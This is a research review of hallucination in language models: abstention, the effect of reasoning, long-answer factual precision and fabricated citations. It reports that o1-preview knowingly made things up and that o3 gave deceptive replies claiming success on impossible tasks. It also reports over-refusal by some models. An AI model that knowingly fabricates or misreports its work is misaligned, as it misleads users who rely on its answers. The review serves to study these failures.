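Shi and colleagues repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" was rewarded. The three larger models then refused between 70% and 99% of unanswerable questions, but the smallest still refused almost none of the unanswerable maths questions. Accuracy on solvable maths problems fell by no more than 5 percentage points on four of the five tests, and by 3 to 10 points on the fifth, which has only 40 problems.

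The models' new caution carried over from maths to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. But every answerable question in the evaluation was mathematical, so the results don't show whether the models also started declining factual questions they could have answered.

Other researchers have found the same decline in abstention in models they didn't train. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that included false premises, missing details and unknown answers. Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining by 24% on average, even in maths and science.

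Reasoning models may sometimes hallucinate even when they have detected that they can't answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but still fail to decline. OpenAI found something similar in o1-preview. Out of about 100,000 responses, an automatic monitor flagged 43 in which the model made something up and its chain of thought showed signs that it knew. This happened mostly when users asked for references that the model couldn't look up.

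Models trained with extensive reinforcement learning don't always hallucinate more than their non-reasoning counterparts. OpenAI trained o1-mini this way, and on SimpleQA it declined about 33% of questions, while GPT-4o mini declined about 1%. o1-mini gave slightly fewer right answers (7% against 9%), so its wrong-answer rate was 30 points lower only because it declined more often. The two models' training differed in many other ways, and OpenAI may well have rewarded caution at another stage.

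### Errors along the chain of thought

The Times article also offered a simpler explanation, that a model risks an error at every step and the errors compound. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and one wrong step ruins the answer, the answer is right only 67% of the time. This explanation fits recall of a single fact poorly, because recall needn't depend on every step. It also leaves out the main attraction of reasoning, that a model can notice a mistake and go back.

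*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares models before and after training with reinforcement learning or long chains of thought, and reports far more hallucination afterwards on three question sets, including TruthfulQA. In a manual check of 200 samples, most errors stemmed from incorrect reasoning steps. The proposed cause is again that the reward scores only the final answer, not the steps. But finding an incorrect step doesn't show that the model would have been right without reasoning, since it might have made the same error without writing it out.

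In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) examined the reasoning chains of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In one example, with little reasoning, the model considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. With more reasoning, it went from "maybe in 2005" to expressing fair confidence in 2005, which was wrong, and supported the guess with invented details. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people.

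They also report that on SimpleQA, wrong answers first appear 17% of the way through longer chains, compared with 46% in shorter ones. This is only weak evidence of bias, because the longer chains had over eight times as many tokens, so the wrong answer appeared after roughly three times as many tokens. The model also kept returning to its guess and growing more confident with no new information to justify it, which is still persuasive evidence of bias.

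### The same model with more or less reasoning

Comparing o3 with o1 mixes reasoning with every other difference between them. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by varying how long each of 14 models reasoned about the same questions, without search. Most of the models were told to answer only when sure. (GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of questions when told this, so the researchers left the instruction out for them.)

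More reasoning usually did little to improve accuracy, and in several models it raised the share of wrong answers. Between the shortest and longest reasoning settings, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4, and it fell by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

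Whether errors rose or fell, most of the change came from how often the models attempted an answer. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors on SimpleQA, 95% were on questions it had previously declined. When longer reasoning removed an error from Grok-3 mini, the model declined to answer 93% of the time and answered correctly 7% of the time. These results support OpenAI's account of o3, and they are better evidence than the PersonQA table because they track individual questions within the same model.

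Zhao and colleagues give a theoretical reason why accuracy stalls. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from the question, so reasoning can only retrieve what the model's parameters already contain. More reasoning sometimes helps with retrieval. Both Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points of accuracy on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, partly because the smaller budget often cut their reasoning short. The limit applies only to right answers, so extra reasoning could still lead a model to conclude that it lacks the fact.

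On AA-Omniscience, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 guessed less often with reasoning on than with it off, whereas gpt-oss-20b guessed more often with reasoning on.

### Different training recipes

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, proposed that such differences between models depend on which stages of reasoning training each has had. Some developers first tune a model on worked chains of thought and then apply reinforcement learning, while others do only one of the two. The table below shows some of the paper's accuracy results without and with reasoning training. In the Qwen3-32B row, both results come from the same model, and only the reasoning mode changes.

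| Training | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Worked examples only | Llama 3.1 8B → R1 distillation | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
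| | Llama 3.3 70B → R1 distillation | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models with both stages improved on both tests, while most of the others got worse on at least one. Yao and colleagues observed that models with only one stage often repeated the same flawed idea in new words. Those with only reinforcement learning also tended to give final answers that didn't match their reasoning. In both groups, token probabilities were a poor guide to accuracy, and a probe of the models' internal activations recovered less information about uncertainty than before. If that holds more widely, some training destroys part of a model's knowledge of its own limits rather than just hiding it.

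Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy and treated a fall in accuracy as a rise in hallucination, but a model that loops until it runs out of space hasn't necessarily asserted anything false. More importantly here, their measure can also miss a rise in hallucination. o3's accuracy on PersonQA was 12 points above o1's, so o3 would count as an improvement even though its wrong answers doubled. The training recipe plausibly affects how well a model retrieves facts, but whether the full recipe reduces false statements is still open. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the question as debated.

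### From o3 to later models

OpenAI changed its training rewards for GPT-5. It gave the reasoning version tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for example because of a broken tool or a missing file, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Shi and colleagues had tried much the same remedy on small models.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies, coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
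| Deceptive replies, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies, questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Recall on AbstentionBench (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The improvement is dramatic on the first three tests, which closely resemble the situations in the training. On AbstentionBench, which covers a much wider range of unanswerable questions, GPT-5 still failed to abstain in almost half the cases where it should have. On SimpleQA, its error rate was only 6 points below o3's. Zhao and colleagues changed GPT-5's error rate by more than that, 9 points, by varying its reasoning effort, although their prompt encouraged the model to decline and so left more room for change.

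GPT-5 and its successors are all reasoning models, but their guessing rate on AA-Omniscience fell sharply with GPT-5.1 and rose again with GPT-5.2. Google's rate nearly halved between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Swings this large between successive reasoning models are hard to explain if reasoning itself sets the rate. They fit the view that particular training runs made o3 and o4-mini less willing than o1 to decline questions. The size of the increase also depended on the test. On PersonQA, o3's error rate was 17 points above o1's, but the gap was only 7 points on SimpleQA, where o1 already declined few questions.

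PersonQA can't settle whether GPT-5 undid the original reversal, because OpenAI left it out of the hallucination results in GPT-5's system card.

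## Factual precision of long answers

A long answer can mix true and false claims, so researchers score each claim separately. On well-documented subjects, the error rate has become very low. In 2023, human checkers found support for only 42% of the claims in biographies written by InstructGPT. By 2025, the GPT-5 family got about 1% of claims wrong on a different set of long answers. But when researchers asked for detailed, sourced answers on specialist subjects in early 2026, even the best model failed more than half the time without web search.

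### Scoring a biography

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later tests adapt. It uses biographies because they contain specific facts rather than opinions, and because Wikipedia covers people fairly well.

They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure, and asked each model for a biography. After they had filtered out replies in which the model declined, InstructGPT split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators compared every statement with English Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is

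$$\text{FActScore} = \text{average over answered prompts of } \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

A biography with 20 supported claims out of 30 scores 67%. Scoring whole sentences would be much cruder, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported claims.

The last row below is calculated from the published averages, so it is approximate.

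| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI (with search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per biography | 26 | 35 | 41 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Claims without support, per biography | 15 | 14 | 12 |

ChatGPT's precision was 16 points higher than InstructGPT's, but its biographies were longer, so each contained almost as many unsupported claims. ChatGPT also declined 14% of the prompts, which presumably helped its score.

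Irrelevant claims count against a model. This matters most for PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person. About 85% of its relevant claims were supported. An unsupported claim isn't always false. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, 13 contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Seven others, such as a role in a well-known film, would probably have appeared in Wikipedia if true, and three were annotators' mistakes.

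The models did much worse on obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest, as one would expect if models mostly invent facts that are rare there. All three models were also less accurate towards the end of a biography, a decline that tests with one-line answers would not detect. Common facts such as nationality and profession tend to come first, and an early mistake can lead to later ones.

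### Longer answers from larger models

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic grader that looks up passages in Wikipedia. They used it to grade biographies that twelve models, including GPT-4, wrote about 500 other people.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 wrote 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37, and declined to answer slightly less often. A GPT-4 biography therefore had roughly two thirds more of both supported and unsupported claims. Precision alone does not reflect this increase in correct information.

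Larger models in the same family were more precise. The best evidence comes from Alpaca, a family of tuned LLaMA models whose precision rose with each step from 7 to 13 to 65 billion parameters. All three sizes answered every prompt and made about 17 claims per answer, so the larger ones must have gained by knowing more, not by writing less or avoiding obscure people. The two Vicuna models are harder to compare because the larger one was more precise but also declined 23% of prompts, compared with 9% for the smaller.

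A precise answer can still leave out important facts. One biography of Mary I of England was accurate but never explained how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Min and colleagues recommend reporting precision alongside the number of claims and the share of prompts the model declined to answer.

### Adding a reward for completeness

In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues, a different team from the one behind SimpleQA, combined precision and completeness in a single score for LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. If an answer has *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, then

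$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}.$$

*P* is precision and *R<sub>K</sub>* is recall. *K* is the assumed number of supported claims a reader wants, since nobody can list every true fact about a subject. An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

Suppose a cautious answer has 10 claims, all supported, and a longer one has 50 claims, of which 40 are supported.

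| | Precision | Recall, *K* = 10 | F1@10 | Recall, *K* = 40 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 25% | 0.40 |
| Long answer | 80% | 100% | 0.89 | 100% | 0.89 |

The short answer scores higher than the long one if the reader wants ten facts (*K* = 10) and much lower if the reader wants forty (*K* = 40). The two scores are equal at *K* = 12.5.

This score tolerates a surprising amount of guessing. Until an answer has *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to

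$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{S+N+K},$$

and one more claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model that scores 0.7 should therefore add any claim that it considers more than 35% likely to be true. Once the answer has *K* supported claims, extra ones help only if they are more reliable than the rest of the answer. A developer who optimized F1@K with a large *K* would get a talkative model, and a developer who optimized precision alone would get a terse one.

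Wei's team tested thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and PaLM 2 families and found that larger models generally had higher F1@K scores. This agrees with the Alpaca result but is harder to interpret, because a larger model can raise its score by being right more often or just by writing more.

### Errors by the grader

LongFact's automatic grader, SAFE, searches Google instead of relying on Wikipedia. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a language model first rewrites the answer as separate claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, the model writes a search query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

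SAFE checks claims against only the snippets on the search results page. It can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote that the snippets omit, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

The FActScore grader also made errors. Without any reference text, ChatGPT as grader estimated that 82% of InstructGPT's claims were supported, while human checkers found 42.5%. Given Wikipedia passages, it estimated 48%. Another version came within two points of the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but scored PerplexityAI ten points too low. That version was worse than ChatGPT at judging individual claims, but its overall scores were close because it wrongly accepted roughly as many claims as it wrongly rejected.

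Small grading errors mattered little when models got 40% of their claims wrong, but they matter a lot when models get only 1% wrong. Suppose a grader catches every false claim but also rejects 2% of true ones. It would measure a 40% error rate as about 41%, and a 1% error rate as about 3%. If the next model halved the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the measured rate would drop only from 3.0% to 2.5%.

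In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI graded claims in answers to LongFact and FActScore prompts, with and without browsing, and to prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use. Fan and colleagues cite its hallucination rate of about 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact without browsing. They consider the test close to saturated because its topics are so well documented online. The 1% isn't directly comparable with the 42% of ChatGPT's claims found unsupported in 2023, because that test included many obscure people and counted irrelevant claims as failures. Models have almost certainly become far more accurate on such prompts, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the improvement.

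### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed the HalluHard test to stay difficult. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A separate language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Except in programming, each message to the tested model includes an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims.

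An automatic judge then extracts claims that cite a source, finds the source, and reads the relevant parts of the full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if the reference is wrong or if the source doesn't support what the model wrote. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when its questions must have answers that don't change over time.

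Programming replies rarely cite anything, so the judge grades each one as a whole. A reply fails if it installs or imports a nonexistent package, calls a nonexistent function, or passes invented arguments to a real function.

The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, or of whole replies for programming. "Thinking" means that the model reasoned before answering.

| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Medicine | Research |
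|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 64.8 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 37.2 | 51.8 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
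| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5 | 48.3 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are the only successive versions compared on HalluHard, and the hallucination rate fell between them by 11 points with reasoning and 13 without it. Larger models also did better in every family. On AA-Omniscience, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer wrong answers than Opus 4.5 by declining more often. It is harder to do this on HalluHard, which asks for a full answer with citations and scores only the claims the model makes, so a model's lack of knowledge is more likely to show in its score.

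### Why the rates are so high

Much of the gap between 1% on LongFact and 60% on HalluHard comes from how failures are defined. HalluHard counts a true statement attached to the wrong source as a hallucination and excludes true statements with no source, so the result doesn't mean that 60% of what Opus 4.5 wrote was false. A rate this high is still a serious problem for a lawyer or doctor who relies on citations to check claims.

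The questions are also more obscure. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Other websites often repeat a paper's title, but its detailed findings may appear only in the paper, so a model can remember that the paper exists but not its findings. In a separate test with 350 short questions, models were more likely to decline when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues also attribute this difference to partial knowledge, since a real but obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data. The models also declined far more often on these short questions than in long answers.

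In conversations about law, research and medicine, failure rates rose from one turn to the next, and models later repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in their first replies. In programming conversations, failure rates fell, apparently because users' requests tend to narrow from building something to fixing one function.

Reasoning cut GPT-5.2's failure rate on the legal questions from 46% without it to 26% at the highest setting, though the medium setting did worse than the low one. Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed at about 45% at every setting, while the number of different sources in its sampled claims rose from 734 to 1,073. The judge samples at most five claims per reply, so the rate doesn't rise just because an answer is longer, but readers of longer answers do get more unsupported claims.

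The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates checked about 120 claims from ten replies on research papers, and agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The judge matched their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. Disagreement on about one claim in eight makes the two-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro meaningless, but it can't explain failure rates of 75% or more. The check covered only research papers, so the judge may be more or less accurate on law and medicine.

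### What web search fixes

Web search almost solves short factual questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, close to the highest score possible given the test's faulty questions. On HalluHard, search halved Opus 4.5's average failure rate but lowered GPT-5.2's by less than a third. It seems to have made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law and Opus 4.5 slightly worse on programming.

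The results for research papers show which failures search fixes and which it doesn't. The middle column below is the total failure rate minus the share of claims with a bad reference.

| Model | Bad reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
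| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Both models found the right source far more often with search. But GPT-5.2 still attached unsupported claims to 49% of its sound references, down from 66% without search. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could find links to but couldn't open.

Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedia-style pages much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited the papers themselves. Part of Opus 4.5's advantage may come from choosing sources it could read, which is sensible but doesn't make it better at reporting research. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned.

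PerplexityAI had a similar weakness in 2023. It cited sources for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so readers could not judge a sentence's accuracy by whether it had a citation.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's recent system cards include a test closer to ordinary use. The company takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, removes identifying details, and has the new model answer. It then measures how often the reply contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user reported.

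OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated reported errors significantly less often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI used the same test for GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, and *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes the model as a "significant step up on factuality".

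The way OpenAI collects the conversations favors new models, because earlier models are tested on questions that one of them has already answered wrongly, much as the 2024 models were on Humanity's Last Exam. The second measure is more biased than the first, since the model that made an error is presumably the most likely to repeat it. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are far higher than in normal use.

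Astra's launch announcement also gave a single hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% after publication and later restored the originals. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI told the magazine most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Noise of that size could explain the revisions, but probably not the whole gap between the models. The same article quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found "barely any details about the evaluation" in the system card, not even the number of test items, which makes it hard to tell what the 4.2% is a percentage of.

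### Whether newer models say less

The share of replies with at least one error depends heavily on reply length. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a reply with 30 claims has a 26% chance of containing an error, and a reply with 15 claims has a 14% chance. A developer could nearly halve the rate by making answers half as long.

OpenAI reports the average number of characters per reply for HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and for HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. It doesn't report reply length for its test of flagged conversations.

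| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 3,616 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 4,863 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 3,400 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 3,308 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 3,818 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 3,228 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 3,185 |

If replies to the flagged conversations changed in the same way, GPT-5.6 Sol's were 15% to 24% shorter than GPT-5.5's, which alone could account for the "slightly fewer" errors. Astra's replies were about as long as Sol's, so length is a poor explanation for the much larger improvement between those two. Better knowledge might explain it, and so might search, since OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the test whether the models could use it.

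Replies have become shorter without becoming less informative, at least for clinicians. HealthBench Professional tends to reward longer answers, yet the score rose from 51 for GPT-5 to 68 for Astra before adjustment for length.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also tried to predict errors in everyday use. It randomly sampled real GPT-5.5 conversations from users who allow their data to be used this way, and had Sol rewrite the last reply. Sol concealed its uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's card also mentions increases in some problems, apparently including fabricated facts, but downplays them because such facts were very rare overall and the grader model was less precise in this category. A random sample avoids the bias of flagged conversations, but it contains so few errors that the grader's mistakes can hide a real change.

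## Fabricated citations when successive models are tested

Checking whether a cited paper exists is easier than checking whether a claim is true, so researchers often test models by asking them for references. In 2023, more than half of the references GPT-3.5 gave in short literature reviews did not exist. The strongest models of late 2026 rarely invent a reference when given the same prompts, although some other models still do. Most of the remaining errors involve real sources, but few studies have measured those errors the same way across generations.

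### Three kinds of error

A fabricated citation refers to a source that doesn't exist. A garbled citation refers to a real source but has errors in details such as the year, authors or page numbers. An unsupported citation describes a real source correctly, but the source doesn't support the claim attached to it.

These errors take different amounts of work to find. Searching a few databases exposes most fabricated citations, and comparing each detail with the database record exposes garbled ones, but finding an unsupported citation requires reading the source. Most studies therefore count fabrications, some count wrong details, and few check whether the source supports the claim.

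### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers for their study *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). The topics suited first-year students and included the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. Walters and Wilder searched for every cited work in library catalogs, Google Scholar and publishers' sites, and checked the relevant journal issue before counting an article as fabricated.

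The last two rows below are calculated from their figures.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Works cited | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated | 55% | 18% |
| Real, with wrong details | 20% | 20% |
| Real and correct | 26% | 62% |

The share of citations that were fabricated fell by two thirds, while the share that were real but contained errors did not change. Walters and Wilder report that the error rate among real citations fell from 43% to 24%, but GPT-4 produced many more real citations, which offset the drop. It also cited almost twice as many works per paper, so the number of fabricated citations per paper fell only from 2.9 to 1.8.

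The improvement was largest for journal articles, where fabrications fell from 73% to 18%. The rate for book chapters was 70% for both models, although they cited only 33 chapters in total. Nearly all the fabricated articles named a real journal, which makes them hard to spot by eye. Errors in real citations were mostly in numbers, such as years, volumes and pages.

The topics were broad and widely written about, so these rates are probably lower than a specialist would have seen. The study also checked only whether the real sources were relevant to the topic, not whether they supported the text.

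Models did not steadily get better at citing real papers after GPT-4. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggested references for passages from 166 machine-learning papers. Only 64% to 68% of the suggestions were real papers, so the newer models were at most slightly better than GPT-4.

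### The same prompts in 2026

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, including the one by Walters and Wilder. They repeated each original setup on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the effect by model release date, then compared the line's value in September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

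Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. The finding on fabricated citations was among those that had expired. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated any. Turner (2026) writes in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, that the best current models fabricate none or almost none.

This is the best evidence of a trend, because the prompts stayed the same while the models changed. However, a finding can be labeled "expired" while models still fabricate references. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so this finding could expire with about one reference in nine still fabricated. The label also describes the fitted trend for the whole group of models, and Queen and Zou note that an effect can remain strong in individual models after the finding has expired.

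The breadth of the student topics also matters. In the same study, hallucinations in niche domains and invented names for software packages had become less common but had not disappeared. The difference between broad and niche topics fits Kalai and Vempala's argument about citations, because training text mentions the standard works on Brexit far more often than it mentions specialist papers.

### Newer small models

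Smaller and cheaper models have improved less consistently. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence, and looked up 69,557 citations in three databases. In two pairs, the models are successive versions from the same developer. The last column gives the median citation count of the real papers each model named, a rough measure of how well known those papers are.

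| Model | Citations | Not verified | Share not verified | Fame of real papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,824 | 3,542 | 45% | 743 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,555 | 406 | 11% | 1,036 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 3,781 | 49% | 743 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 3,885 | 57% | 362 |

GPT-5 mini's fabricated citation rate is a quarter of its predecessor's, partly because it gave less than half as many references. It gave about 1,100 fewer real references and 3,100 fewer that Naser couldn't verify. It also cited better-known papers. It was similarly cautious on SimpleQA Verified.

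Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, cited more obscure papers than Haiku 3.5 and failed more often, even though it declined most questions on SimpleQA Verified. A model's caution about answering questions evidently doesn't carry over to requests for a reading list. This may be because asking for references implies that some exist, so an empty list looks like a failure to help.

In both comparisons within a model family, the larger model had a smaller share of unverified citations. The share fell from 23% for GPT-5 nano to 11% for GPT-5 mini, and from 49% for Llama 4 Scout to 34% for Llama 4 Maverick. This is some support for Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that limited capacity causes fabrication.

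An unverified citation may still be real. A second model with web search checked 75 of the citations that Naser had classed as hallucinated and found that 8 were real.

### Requests for recent papers

All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones. The average unverified shares were 74% and 55%. (Both are well above the 42% for all citations in the audit, so they must come from only some of the prompts.)

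In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) tested how instructions that a company or user might impose affect citations. They gave four models 144 questions from six broad fields and asked for a paragraph with a structured reference list, without search. They then repeated each question with added instructions. One required papers from a particular period, typically five years long and always ending in 2025. Another asked for several groups of related work, with eight references instead of five. A third told the model not to claim access to its training documents.

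The table shows the share of citations that an automatic check matched to a real work.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 24% | 9% | 7% |
| Date limit | 12% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Survey | 48% | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| No claim of access | 35% | 18% | 8% | 5% |
| All three | 11% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Of the three instructions, the date limit reduced the reliability of citations by far the most. The models almost never broke it, with at most 3% of citations falling outside the required years, but most of the references they supplied, complete with journals and authors, could not be matched to any publication. Checking only whether replies followed the instructions would therefore have missed the problem. Models' training data also contain the least about recent papers, if they cover them at all.

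These results are poor for a 2026 paper, but the models tested are older; GPT-4o and both open models date from 2024. The study is therefore better evidence of what causes models to fabricate citations than of how often current models do so.

### Where the line falls between fabricated and garbled

Many of the citations in that study were neither clearly real nor clearly fabricated. The check compared each one with database records and gave the closest match a score:

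$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v,$$

where *t*, *a*, *y* and *v* measure, from 0 to 1, how well the title, authors, year and venue agree. A score of at least 0.85 counted as real, a score below 0.60 as fabricated, and anything between as unresolved.

A citation with the right title, year and journal but the wrong authors scores 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80, so it is classed as unresolved. Naser gave 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, with a pass mark of 80, so the same citation would count as real with exactly 80 points. Walters and Wilder required at least a near match on both title and authors, so they would presumably have called it fabricated. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* (Fiorillo, 2026) puts such mixtures of real elements in a separate category.

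With no added instructions, 28% of GPT-4o's citations were fabricated and another 48% were unresolved. When Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 unresolved citations by hand, they judged 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real. If the same proportions held for GPT-4o, about half its citations were fabricated, compared with the 18% Walters and Wilder found for the older GPT-4 in 2023. However, the newer study asked more specific questions and checked citations against two databases, whereas Walters and Wilder searched by hand. Rates from different studies can't be combined into a trend, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

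Results also depend on which models are tested. *GhostCite* (2026) compared 13 models on one task and found rates of invalid citations ranging from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan, Tencent's model.

### Medical references with web search

A chatbot's references may contain many errors even when it can search the web, though search should make invented papers less likely. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from orthopedic guidelines into questions and had five medical students each ask ChatGPT-5 every question, with web search available but not required. Of the 2,736 references, 7% were fabricated, 44% were real but contained errors, and 49% were correct in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 replies had a reference list with no errors.

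An earlier study of GPT-4o mini, using one of the same guidelines, found that 7.9% of references were fabricated. The two rates are almost equal, but Bernstein and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from this because the prompts, guidelines and access to search differed. Their standard was also strict enough that a real study counted as fabricated if PubMed, the main index of medical papers, didn't list it, and a reference counted as incorrect if one digit of its PubMed number was wrong.

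Fabrication was much rarer in a test of newer models by Shin and colleagues, reported in Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026). The researchers had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. About 12% of GPT-5.5's references had a problem, as did 29% of Claude's and 30% of Gemini's. Only 0.6% of these problems were outright fabrications, or fewer than one in 500 of all references. In 77% of the problems, the PubMed number was valid but belonged to a different article.

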